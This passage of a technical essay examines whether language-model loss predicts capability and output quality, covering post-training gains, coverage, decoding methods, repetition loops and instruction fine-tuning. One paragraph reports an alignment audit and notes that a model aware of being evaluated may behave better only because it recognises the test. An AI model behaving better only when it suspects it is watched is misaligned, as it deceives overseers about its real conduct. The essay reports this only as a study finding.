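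From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose 22 points while the loss fell by only 0.002. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, which scores 176.4, the index rose another 27 points, but the loss fell by 0.14. Loss is the least reliable guide for GPT-4.5, which predicted text better than o3's base model but scored 12 points lower than o3.

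Better prediction does seem to have helped GPT-4.5, which scored 10 points above GPT-4o. GPT-4o is the fairer comparison because neither model had the long training in reasoning that o1 and o3 had. Faisal quotes Kaplan as saying that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. A good base model has a certain level of ability, and post-training can add a little or a lot.

Among Anthropic's recent models, loss does much better:

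| Claude model, 2026 | Loss | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Among the seven models, the one with the lower loss has the higher score in 20 of the 21 possible pairs. In the exception, Opus 5.5 scores higher than the August internal model despite having a higher loss. This is weaker evidence that loss predicts quality than it appears, because Anthropic presumably improved its post-training over the same months, and sorting the models by date would put them in nearly the same order.

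All this concerns capability, which is different from perceived quality. Benchmarks mostly consist of problems whose answers a program can mark, and a model can solve such a problem but explain the solution badly. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, has the lowest loss of any model OpenAI had released by November 2026 and a very high index score, but it also drew the complaints about confusing messages that Willison mentioned. Kaplan's figures can therefore show how far loss predicts whether a model can do a task, but they do not measure whether people find the result clear or well laid out, or would get the same answer tomorrow.

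机器之心 reports figures from Anthropic that come a little closer to measuring how a model treats its users. They are from an automated audit of four models that went through post-training at the same time. Lower scores mean less misaligned behavior, which is roughly behavior that goes against what the developers intended. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67, so the models with larger and stronger bases behaved better. Kaplan suggests that a stronger base generalizes better from alignment training, but he calls the evidence preliminary. One reason for caution is that Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness of being evaluated, and a model that recognizes a test may behave better for that reason alone.

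### Nineteen open models

Comparisons such as GPT-4o against o3 show that post-training can matter a great deal, but they are a few cases chosen to make the point. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (November 2026), Vladimir Ivanov tried to measure the effect across a whole group of models. Ivanov used models whose parameters anyone can download, which made it possible to run every base model on the same text.

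The sample was every reasoning model with a known base model and a score on Epoch's index, except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too big for the available machine. That left 19 models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. Ivanov collected web text, code and miscellaneous writing that was newer than any model's training data, and adjusted the losses for differences between tokenizers. The regression was a straight-line formula:

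index = a + b × (loss of the base model) + c × (release date of the finished model)

The fit was good, with an R² of 0.90. The estimate of c, the yearly gain for models whose base loss stays the same, was 6.9 points, with a 95 percent interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open reasoning models gained 13.3 points a year over the period, so models with equally good bases improved 52 percent as fast, with an interval of 35 to 75 percent.

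The R² of 0.90 is for loss and date together, not for loss alone. Date is also a rather crude proxy for post-training, because it captures anything that changed from one year to the next, including longer reasoning before each answer and possibly training data that more closely resembled the benchmarks. Every model in the sample was already a reasoning model, so the regression measures how much post-training for reasoning improved, whereas the jump from GPT-4o to o3 includes the introduction of that training.

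Ord also questioned OpenAI's record on the grounds that measuring loss on code makes recent models look better, because developers now train them on more code. Ivanov's data eases this doubt, since the losses on web text, code and miscellaneous text correlated strongly, and the choice between them hardly affected the 52 percent figure. Restricting the analysis to a single company's models could change the figure more, though the original stayed within the error bars. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models like GPT and Claude.

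### Higher loss before fine-tuning, better results after

In the examples so far, post-training improved base models of similar quality by different amounts, but it can also reverse which of two base models is better. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) gives an example involving weight decay, a routine setting in the original training. It shrinks all of a model's parameters slightly towards zero at each step, which discourages very large values. Developers usually choose the strength of weight decay that gives the lowest loss.

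The researchers trained base models with different strengths of weight decay and then fine-tuned them on particular tasks. Models with stronger weight decay gained more from fine-tuning, and some that started with a higher loss performed better in the end. In those cases, a developer who chose the base model with the lower loss would have rejected the better one. The researchers call this ability to benefit from further training plasticity. Loss on held-out text does not measure it, because the model is not trained further during the measurement.

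According to 机器之心, Kaplan lists other choices that can raise a base model's loss without harming the finished product. These include how a developer reduces the learning rate towards the end of training, adding a second training objective alongside prediction, and using test data in a format the model has rarely seen. He worries that companies would drift towards such choices if regulators or agreements set limits based on loss, since customers don't pay for low loss. These choices matter just as much to an engineer who has no such motive and only wants to know which of two models is better.

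In a footnote, Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, but it could be arbitrarily capable. A user might notice that it misspells words like "zebra" and otherwise be perfectly happy with it.

### Coverage

A better predictor is usually, but not always, easier to turn into a good assistant. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain this by arguing that later training needs a base model that produces good answers at least occasionally, and that average loss is an unreliable measure of whether it does.

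Best-of-N is the simplest method that depends on how often the model produces a good answer. The model writes N answers to the same prompt, and a separate scorer picks the best one. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, the probability that at least one of N succeeds is 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ. With 50 attempts, this is about 99.5% for a model that succeeds one time in ten, and about 0.5% for a model that succeeds one time in 10,000.

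The coverage profile is a way of counting how many answers are out of reach. Let p(y|x) be the probability of answer y to prompt x in the data, and q(y|x) the probability the model gives it. For a number N, the profile is

Cov_N = the probability that p(y|x) / q(y|x) ≥ N, when x and y come from the data

It is the share of the data's answers to which the model gives a probability at least N times too low, so lower is better. Using the ratio instead of q alone avoids penalizing a model just because an answer can be phrased in many ways. If people spread their replies evenly over a thousand phrasings, a model that does the same gives each one a probability of only 0.001, but the ratio is still 1.

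In an invented example, every question has exactly one right answer, so p is 1 for that answer. Model A gives it a probability of 0.1 on every question. Model B gives it 0.99 on 80 percent of the questions and 0.0001 on the rest.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per answer | 2.30 | 1.85 |
| Right on the first attempt | 10% | 79% |
| Right at least once in 5 attempts | 41% | 80% |
| Right at least once in 50 attempts | 99% | 80% |
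| Cov₅ | 100% | 20% |
| Cov₅₀ | 0% | 20% |

Model B has the lower loss and is much better for a user who asks once. With five attempts and a scorer that recognizes the right answer, B is still ahead, in line with Cov₅. With 50 attempts, Model A is better, which Cov₅₀ predicts and the loss does not. Because the better model depends on the number of attempts, N, the measure is a profile over different values of N.

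Loss and coverage do have a connection. Write r for the ratio p/q. The average of ln r is then the forward divergence KL, the model's extra loss per answer. The average of 1/r over the data is at most 1, because it adds up probabilities from q. So the average of ln r − 1 + 1/r is at most KL. That expression is never negative, and above r = 1 it grows with r, which gives

Cov_N ≤ KL / (ln N − 1 + 1/N)

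If a model's loss is 0.5 nats per answer above the minimum, the model can make at most 14 percent of answers a hundred or more times too rare. This limit is meaningful for short answers, and it explains why lowering the loss usually helps.

The guarantee fails for long answers because the extra loss adds up over the tokens. An excess of 0.05 nats per token comes to 20 nats over a 400-token answer, so the formula gives a limit above 100 percent for any practical N. Two very different models could have this loss. One might fall 20 nats short on every answer, making each almost 500 million times too rare. The other might match the data perfectly on 98 percent of answers and fall 1,000 nats short on the remaining 2 percent, perhaps because they are in a language it handles poorly. Best-of-N would have almost no chance of reproducing the data's answers with the first model but would work in nearly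 all cases with the second.

Chen and colleagues prove that next-token training nevertheless tends to produce good coverage, and that coverage can improve faster than the loss because it lacks this dependence on length. Coverage is a more exact version of Pachocki's idea of latent ability. Reinforcement learning strengthens good answers that the model has written itself, so the model must already be able to produce some. If a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and the training program samples 64 answers to a prompt, the chance that at least one is good is about 0.6 percent.

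For ordinary prose, developers can't look up the ratio that coverage depends on, because nobody knows p. A model that answers well in wording people never use would also get a very poor coverage profile. Best-of-N also depends on a scorer that can tell which answer is best. A program can check a mathematical proof, but the scorer for a letter of condolence has to be a person or a model trained to imitate one, and either may choose the wrong letter.

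## Probable text, dull text and repetition loops

A decoding method has to choose every token in an answer before a scorer can compare finished answers. Next-token training makes real text probable, but searching for the most probable text works badly for stories, essays and conversation, because the output turns bland and soon repeats itself. Developers avoid this by adding randomness, dropping unlikely tokens and penalizing repetition, but each of these methods has drawbacks.

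### How decoding methods choose a token

Greedy decoding (temperature zero) takes the most probable token at every step, but it can miss the most probable text. Suppose an answer begins with "The" with probability 0.5 or "In" with probability 0.4. If the most likely word after "The" has probability 0.3, while "fact" follows "In" with probability 0.9, greedy decoding produces a two-word opening with probability 0.15, even though "In fact" has probability 0.36.

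Beam search avoids this mistake by keeping several unfinished texts at once. With a beam of two, it extends each text with every token in the vocabulary, one at a time, multiplies the probabilities, and keeps the two most probable results. In the example, it still has both "The" and "In" after the first step, so it finds "In fact" at the second. Like greedy decoding, it involves no randomness.

Sampling picks the next token at random according to the probabilities. Pure sampling uses the model's own probabilities, and other methods change them first. A model computes a raw score u for each token, called a logit, and a temperature t turns the logits into probabilities:

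pᵢ = exp(uᵢ / t) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / t)

At t = 1 these are the model's original probabilities. Lowering t to 0.5 squares each of them and rescales the results so they add up to one, which makes large probabilities larger and small ones much smaller. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both methods then rescale the remaining probabilities and sample from them.

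Here is what these methods do to an invented set of probabilities for the word after "I really like":

| Token | Pure sampling | Temperature 0.5 | Top-k, k = 2 | Nucleus, p = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | 40% | 55% | 57% | 44% |
| music | 30% | 31% | 43% | 33% |
| dogs | 20% | 14% | 0 | 22% |
| chocolate | 1% | 0.03% | 0 | 0 |
| 9,000 unsuitable tokens together | 9% | under 0.001% | 0 | 0 |

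The last row matters because an answer has many tokens. If every position were like this one, pure sampling would produce about 18 unsuitable tokens in a 200-token answer. Sampling at a mild temperature of 0.9 would still produce about six.

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced nucleus sampling in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* to cut off the unreliable tail of low-probability tokens. They preferred it to top-k because the number of sensible next words varies so much. There is hardly more than one after "the United States of", but there may be hundreds after "I really like". Any fixed k is therefore too large for the first phrase or too small for the second, whereas the nucleus shrinks when the model is more confident.

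### Why the most probable text is poor

Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 Large continue the openings of 5,000 web pages with each method, for up to 200 tokens. They calculated the perplexity of the continuations from GPT-2's own probabilities and counted how many ended with a phrase repeated at least three times. HUSE, in the last column, measures how hard it is to tell the model's texts from human ones, based on the model's probabilities and people's ratings of how typical each text seems. Higher HUSE scores are better.

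| Source of the text | Perplexity of the text | Ends in repetition | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% | 0.67 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.82 | 0.28% | 0.94 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% | 0.97 |
| People | 12.38 | 0.28% | |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% | 0.79 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% | 0.19 |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% | 0.08 |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% | |
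| Beam search, 16 texts | 1.48 | 28.94% | |

The texts at the two ends of the table are bad in different ways. Given a news item about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, beam search repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. Pure sampling produced text that quoted "Bolivian Cavalleros" as saying "Lunch, marge."

HUSE rises as the texts become more probable, peaks close to the perplexity of human writing, and then collapses. Part of the collapse occurs because HUSE also penalizes a method for lack of variety. But in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020), Hugh Zhang and others found that people's ratings of quality alone also rose with a text's likelihood up to a point and then fell.

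Even a perfect model would have this problem to some extent. If a coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, but a typical sequence has about 30 tails. The all-heads sequence has a loss of 0.36 nats per flip, and a typical sequence has 0.61. Similarly, a text made up entirely of likely words has a low loss but is not typical of what people write.

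Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that people try to be informative rather than state the obvious, as the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation suggest, and so rarely write a passage in which every word is predictable. They doubt that larger models with the same training objective would avoid producing overly predictable text.

Favouring probable tokens also makes text dull before it makes it repetitive. In *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) recorded a model's most probable token at each position in some Wikipedia articles. The predictions contained 11,600 different tokens, compared with 18,900 in the articles. Each prediction may have been the best guess, but together they left out most of the rare words that make writing specific.

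Beam search does much better at translation, where the source text tightly constrains the output. But Holtzman and colleagues cite reports that very wide beams make even translations worse.

### Larger models still drift

A perfect model would write text with the same distribution as human text, so its average loss on its own text, the entropy H(q), would equal its loss on human text, H(p, q). Cao, Valiant and Liang use this equality as a test in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025), and call a model that passes it entropy calibrated. A model with too much entropy tends to write incoherently, and one with too little tends to repeat itself.

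The idea comes from *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, a 2019 paper that showed that the entropy of each new word rises as GPT-2 generates text. Cao and colleagues asked whether the problem goes away in larger models. They had base models with about 0.5 to 70 billion parameters continue Wikipedia articles, stories and solutions to programming problems for up to 1,024 tokens. The loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly from beginning to end, but the entropy of the models' own text rose, which is a form of exposure bias. On articles and stories, entropy rose about as fast in the largest models as in the smallest.

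Cao and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of how writing goes off course. Suppose the learner has seen m tokens in training and loses the thread whenever it writes something it saw only once. Suppose also that the frequency of the i-th most common item is proportional to 1/i^α. The chance of writing a once-seen item then shrinks in proportion to

m^(1/α − 1)

For the stories, α was 1.114, which gives an exponent of about −0.10, so reducing the error tenfold would take ten billion times as much data. More training text makes the old rare items familiar but also introduces new ones. Code has a thinner tail of rare items, with an α of 1.5 and an exponent of −0.33, so the same reduction would take a thousand times as much data.

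The measured exponents roughly fit this. They ranged from about 0 to −0.13 for articles and stories, and from −0.2 to −0.35 for code, depending on the model family. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that three sets of texts are too few to establish the relationship.

A larger model predicts each token better, but its errors build up at a rate similar to a smaller model's, so the temperature at which entropy matched loss was similar across sizes. This would explain why users of large models still exclude the least likely tokens about as much as users of small ones.

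Lowering the temperature makes a model give less probability to the rarer words people use. The usual loss figures don't reflect this because they are computed from the unadjusted probabilities. When Cao and colleagues computed the loss from the adjusted probabilities, it rose. Instruction tuning, a form of post-training, also lowered entropy and raised loss, and left some of the largest models with too little entropy. Chat models can therefore write long, coherent answers even though their base models drift, but they cover less of what people might have written.

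In theory, a model could avoid this trade-off. Cao and colleagues prove that a decoding method can correct the entropy without raising the loss if it lowers each candidate token's probability according to the entropy of the text likely to follow it. A rare word would keep its probability if the text after it is usually predictable, while a word that tends to lead to erratic text would lose some. The proof assumes that a network can learn to predict this future entropy accurately. The method is also impractical because it would need a separate predictor for every position and every token in the vocabulary.

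### Loops

Cutting off the tail deals with gibberish but can leave repetition. Google's Gemma 4 models, released in 2026, still fall into repetition loops when asked for long lists of facts. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe a typical case in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* When asked to list the 88 constellations, the smallest model got most of the first 47 right and then gave "Volans" for the remaining 41. It looped in seven of eight attempts at this prompt with ordinary sampling settings.

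Welleck and colleagues measured repetition in 2019 by training a Transformer on Wikipedia and having it continue passages with greedy decoding. In its continuations, 43 percent of the n-grams (short runs of words) were repeats, compared with 0.5 percent in human text. When continuing a passage about the languages in a song, the model repeated "Portuguese" dozens of times in a row.

"Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training" attributes dull, repetitive text to the training objective, which rewards good probabilities across the whole vocabulary but depends little on which token ranks first, and is never computed on a whole generated text. The paper proposes unlikelihood training, which adds a penalty of −ln(1 − p(c)) for an unwanted token c, where p(c) is the probability the model gives that token. The penalty is 2.3 when p(c) is 0.9, and only 0.1 when p(c) is 0.1. To reduce repetition,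 the method has the trained model write continuations and penalizes every token that belongs to a repeated phrase.

After 1,500 such updates, mixed with ordinary training, the share of repeated four-word sequences fell from 44 to 14 percent in greedy text and from 52 to 2 percent in beam-search text. People preferred the new model's beam-search text in 71 percent of comparisons. Yet its perplexity on human text only moved from 25.64 to 25.42, so comparing the two models by loss would have shown almost no difference.

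Once a loop has started, it strengthens itself. Holtzman and colleagues found that, for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including random ones, the probability of a phrase rises each time it is repeated. This is reasonable as prediction, because a document with the same line ten times in a row is probably a log file or a chorus, where the line is likely to appear again.

In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) gave 11 open models with up to 9 billion parameters prompts containing up to 200 copies of a sentence. Depending on the model, it took 5 to 71 copies before half of the sentences had a probability of at least 0.9 for every next token in the loop.

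Once every token in a repetition loop has a probability of at least 0.9, nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 cannot leave the loop, because the nucleus contains only the token that continues it. Suppose a loop is ten tokens long and each token has a probability of 0.95. Pure sampling has about a 40 percent chance of leaving the loop in each round, since 0.95¹⁰ is about 0.60. Nucleus sampling has no chance of leaving unless one of the probabilities falls below 0.9.

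Removing the cutoff does not solve the problem, though. Of 360 lists, tables and similar outputs from Qwen3-4B, 59 looped until they reached the length limit under the recommended settings. Without the cutoff, at a temperature of 0.6, 53 still did. Removing the cutoff makes it possible to escape a loop, but escape is still too unlikely to make much difference within 3,000 tokens. Raising the temperature to 1 reduced the number to 24.

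### Whether the data or the network is to blame

*Repetition In Repetition Out* argues that loops come from the training text. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) sorted the passages in each of five text collections by how often word pairs recurred within them, split each collection into six equal parts, and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text, and they amplified the repetition more than tenfold. The repetition in the training text was not a sign of bad writing, since an article about generals' uniforms, for instance, has to repeat "generals" and "rows of buttons".

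To test the cause, Li and colleagues hid repeated phrases in the preceding text from the model during training, so that it could not learn to rely on them. This greatly reduced the loops. They argue that unlikelihood training and several other remedies also work by penalizing repetition in the training text.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Meta's Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, repeated 48 percent of its word pairs under greedy decoding. Fine-tuning it on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers with little repetition, reduced that to 15 percent. Fine-tuning it on instructions made from Wikipedia articles, which repeat themselves about twice as much as Alpaca, raised it to 54 percent. So the instruction format alone did not prevent repetition. Larger models repeated themselves less, but only up to a point, and a 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself a lot.

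Others look for the cause in the parts of the trained network that copy earlier text. Lazaridis and colleagues reversed the sign of a single neuron's output, which removed the constellation model's loops on the prompts they had used for the search. On new prompts and seeds, similar edits to four Gemma 4 models cut the number of loops from 46 to 12 in 384 attempts. But the neurons that looked most important differed from one example to the next, so the edits did not reveal a general loop mechanism. The results are also consistent with the explanation from data, because the neurons got their roles from training on data.

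A better argument that the network contributes to repetition is that models trained on the same text can behave differently. Vera Zúñiga (2026) compared 17 models in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*. Each model saw only the last two tokens and always picked the most probable next one, starting from 96 random pairs. Pythia-160M ended up repeating a single token forever from 43 percent of the starts, and GPT-Neo-125M from 5 percent, although both are Transformers of similar size trained on the Pile. Training a larger Pythia model on a version of the Pile with most duplicates removed hardly changed its result.

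That measurement is far removed from ordinary writing, and Vera Zúñiga says that comparing finished models cannot refute an experiment that changed the training data. The two findings are compatible. Li and colleagues showed that repetitive data causes loops, and the Pile comparison suggests that how a developer builds and trains a model affects how many loops the same data produces.

### Why reasoning models loop

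Loops had become rare in chat models by the early 2020s but came back with reasoning models. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied them in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* They gave open models the problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school contest, and collected 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times.

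At temperature zero, every reasoning model tested looped in some of its responses. Among the Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 76 percent of its responses and the 32-billion-parameter model in 37 percent. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 percent, but QwQ-32B, the teacher model whose reasoning it was trained to imitate, looped in only 4 percent. OpenThinker3-1.5B also looped more often on harder problems, in 51 percent of its attempts at the hardest and 13 percent at the easiest.

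The most informative of these results is that the student loops much more often than its teacher. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop just as rarely, so most of the student's loops must come from errors in what it learned. In one response, the student was working out how many ways letters could be paired into two-letter words. It began sensibly, then kept restating how each word is formed until it ran out of tokens. When the researchers gave the teacher the same text up to the start of the final loop, the teacher made progress.

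Pipis and colleagues explain how this can happen with a short piece of mathematics, their Proposition 3.1. Suppose there are n equally common kinds of situation, and each has its own correct next step. In every situation, the training text takes the correct step with probability 1 − p and does something easy, such as restating a known fact, with probability p. Now suppose the learner cannot tell the situations apart. It has to use the same probabilities in all of them, and its loss is lowest when those match the overall frequencies:

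probability of the easy action = p

probability of each next step = (1 − p) / n

With p = 0.3 and five situations the learner cannot tell apart, the restatement gets a probability of 0.30 and each of the five steps gets 0.70 / 5 = 0.14. Greedy decoding therefore picks the restatement every time, even though the training text usually moved on. At p = 0.3, three confusable situations are enough for this to happen. A learner that recognized the situation would give the correct step 0.70, and greedy decoding would pick it. More training on the same loss will not help unless the learner finds a way to tell the situations apart, because 0.30 and 0.14 are already the best probabilities it can give without one.

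Random sampling breaks the loop without changing these numbers. At temperature 1, the confused learner restates the fact 30 percent of the time, takes a wrong step 56 percent of the time, and takes the right one 14 percent of the time. If it can always undo a wrong step and try again, it needs about seven attempts on average to move forward, compared with 1.4 for a perfect learner, so its answer is much longer.

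Pipis and colleagues saw this in a small Transformer trained on walks through a simple maze with five corridors. The walks followed the probabilities above, going back to the start 30 percent of the time. Choosing the right corridor was hard to learn, and going back was easy. With greedy decoding, the model mostly shuttled between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in 5 percent of cases, compared with 20 percent for guessing a corridor. When the training walks also explored wrong corridors, the model reached the goal 72 percent of the time at temperature 1, but its walks averaged 67 steps, compared with 25 for a perfect learner.

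Randomness works well, however, when the errors are small. In another version, the training walks chose among the corridors at random, and the model learned probabilities close to the correct 20 percent each. But it slightly favored the same corridors on every visit, so greedy decoding entered them repeatedly and reached the goal only 44 percent of the time. A little randomness raised this to 99 percent, with walks no longer than the teacher's.

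The results for the real reasoning models were more like those for the hard maze. At higher temperatures, the OpenThinker3 students almost stopped looping but still wrote substantially longer responses than their teacher. A developer who checked only for loops would wrongly conclude that raising the temperature had solved the problem.

### Penalizing repetition

Users of open models often add a penalty for repetition during decoding. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the logit of every token that has already appeared, and a frequency penalty subtracts more the more often the token has appeared. Another method, called the repetition penalty, divides the positive logits of those tokens by a set number and multiplies the negative ones by it. N-gram blocking forbids repeating any sequence of n tokens.

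These methods penalize words that the text needs again as well as loops. With a repetition penalty of 1.3, a logit of 20 falls to 15.4, which divides the token's odds against an unused token by about 100. Programs constantly reuse a few commands and punctuation marks, so this is enough to break them. Lazaridis and colleagues used this setting when they asked a Gemma 4 model for a Rust program. In 22 of 30 attempts, the code got steadily worse until it reached the length limit. At one point, the model replaced the real command "writeln!" with an invented one, "writable!". The penalty also affected refusals, changing "I cannot help with that" to "I cannot help with thus". At a penalty of 1.15, the code was fine.

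Don't Repeat Yourself, or DRY, is a more selective penalty that Philipp Weidmann proposed in 2024 and that several popular programs for running open models have adopted. Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Don't Repeat Yourself*. At each step, DRY checks whether the latest tokens match an earlier passage, and penalizes only the token that would continue the match. If the match is n tokens long, it subtracts

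λ × β^(n − L)

from that token's logit, provided n is at least L. With the common settings λ = 0.8, β = 1.75 and L = 2, a match of three tokens costs 1.4, which divides the odds by four. A match of six costs 7.5 and divides them by about 1,800. Line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks interrupt the match and are exempt from the penalty, so that the model can reuse bullet points and speakers' names.

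In three models with up to 7 billion parameters, 12.4 percent of tokens continued a repeated passage of four or more tokens. DRY reduced this share to 6.5 percent, the ordinary repetition penalty to 8.3 percent, and n-gram blocking to 4.3 percent. But on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, n-gram blocking lowered accuracy on tests of knowledge and arithmetic by more than ten percentage points. DRY had no measurable effect on accuracy in those tests. When human raters compared the formatting of answers, they preferred DRY in 64 percent of cases and the repetition penalty in 8 percent, often noting that the repetition penalty had broken bulleted lists.

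Chen and Wang found two weaknesses that this evaluation had missed. The exempt punctuation keeps matches short, so the penalty never grows large enough to end a loop in text full of colons and quotation marks. When they inserted a colon after every six tokens, DRY failed to end 61 percent of the loops that nucleus sampling could not end. With a colon after every eight tokens, DRY ended almost all of them. This matters because their models looped most often when writing structured data.

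DRY also lowered accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 points. This contradicts Weidmann and colleagues, who found that DRY does no harm, though they tested a much larger model. A loss is plausible because a derivation repeats the same expressions from line to line, and DRY penalizes them after only a few matching tokens.

Chen and Wang propose penalizing a passage according to how many times it has recurred instead of how long the match is. With this rule in place of DRY's, the models kept their normal accuracy in mathematics, and only one of 1,800 structured outputs looped to the length limit, compared with 150 under DRY. None of these penalties depends on whether the user wants the repetition, and the new one still interfered with requests for exact copying. On a strict copying test, one model succeeded 126 times out of 160 with no penalty, 76 with the new rule and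 29 with DRY.

### Low perplexity in generated text

Perplexity measures a model well when the text comes from people, but a low perplexity does not reliably indicate quality in generated text. In Holtzman and colleagues' experiment, greedy text had a perplexity of 1.50, compared with 12.38 for human writing, yet almost three quarters of the greedy texts ended in a loop.

Repetition loops score well because the model predicts repeated text easily, so each extra copy of a sentence improves the score while making the text worse. If a sentence's tokens have an average loss of 3 nats the first time it appears and 0.05 nats every time after that, one copy has a perplexity of 20. Twenty copies in a row have an average loss of 0.20 nats and a perplexity of 1.2.

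Holtzman and colleagues recommend aiming for the perplexity of human text instead of the lowest possible perplexity. This rules out both greedy decoding, whose perplexity is too low, and pure sampling, whose perplexity is too high. But perplexity is an average, so bad writing can still match the human figure. If half the tokens of a text come from a loop with a perplexity of 1.5 and the other half are gibberish with a perplexity of 102, the whole text has a perplexity of 12.4, the same as human text.

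## Following instructions and keeping to a format

An answer can be fluent, free of repetition and as predictable as human writing, and still not be what the user asked for. A base model has learned how documents continue, and on the web a request can be followed by many things besides an answer. Post-training trains the model to answer requests, and its first stage uses the same next-token loss as pretraining.

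### From continuing a request to answering it

When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 wrote more requests of the same kind. Suppose the original request appears on ten web pages, and is followed by another request on seven, a teacher's comment on two, and an explanation for a child on one. A model with the lowest possible loss would then write another request 70 percent of the time and an explanation 10 percent.

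Users can make a model more likely to follow instructions by making the prompt look like the start of a more suitable document, for instance by putting a few answered requests at the top. To compare GPT-3 fairly with InstructGPT, two researchers working with Ouyang and colleagues each spent an hour searching for the best such opening. It helped GPT-3 considerably, but supervised fine-tuning helped more.

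Fine-tuning changes the documents instead of the prompt. Each training text consists of a request, a marker that ends the user's turn, a good answer, and a marker that ends the answer. Developers usually compute the loss on the answer only:

L = −(1/|A|) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), added up over the positions i in A

A is the set of positions in the answer, including the end marker, and |A| is the number of those positions. If the request has 40 tokens and the answer has 200, the sum has 200 terms, but the request is still part of the model's input when it predicts each answer token. Because the sum leaves out the request, training does not adjust the model to predict what users will ask.

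In the fine-tuning data, an answer follows every request, so the model learns to predict one. Fine-tuning also teaches the model when to stop, since a base model may keep generating text after it has answered a question. The fine-tuned model gives the end marker a high probability when an answer is complete, and the program stops when decoding picks that marker.

### Better ratings with a worse loss

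In 2022, contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and predicts web text far better than a model with 1.3 billion. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85 percent of comparisons, and in 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt began with a carefully chosen opening. Many test prompts came from customers already using earlier InstructGPT models, which could have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results were much the same on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3.

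These InstructGPT models had also gone through preference training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of supervised fine-tuning. In the supervised stage, Ouyang and colleagues trained for 16 passes through the contractors' answers. The loss on held-out answers began to rise after the first pass, but the reward model's scores and people's ratings kept improving, so they chose the final supervised model by its reward-model score.

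A likely reason is that, with more passes, a model becomes more confident in its own way of answering. It then gives less probability to the particular words a contractor chose, which raises the loss. Readers see only the model's answer, so the higher loss gives them no reason to rate it lower. Guo and colleagues found a milder version of this in their tests with invented facts, where mean loss rose much faster than the share of wrong answers.

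The choice of training text matters too. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of standard language-processing tasks rewritten as instructions. Contractors rated both models slightly below the one fine-tuned on contractors' answers. The researchers point out that these collections favor tasks with answers that are easy to grade, like classification and question answering. Such tasks made up only about 18 percent of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57 percent.

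Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, tested how little fine-tuning a good base model needs. They trained Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples with the ordinary supervised loss and no preference training. Three quarters of the examples came from online communities such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and they wrote most of the rest themselves in a uniform style. They found that perplexity did not correlate with answer quality, and they report in an appendix that quality even rose as perplexity on held-out text got worse. So instead of using perplexity, they chose a version by hand from between the fifth and tenth passes through the training data, using 50 held-out prompts.

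People found LIMA's answers at least as good as GPT-4's on 43 percent of 300 test prompts, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, on 65 percent. The researchers examined 50 of LIMA's answers closely, and 44 met the prompt's requirements. Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in its original training, and that post-training teaches it which format to use with users. Their results support this conclusion about how a model presents its answers, but the later gains from reinforcement learning, such as those between GPT-4o and o3, are hard to describe as a change of format.

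### Instructions that a program can check

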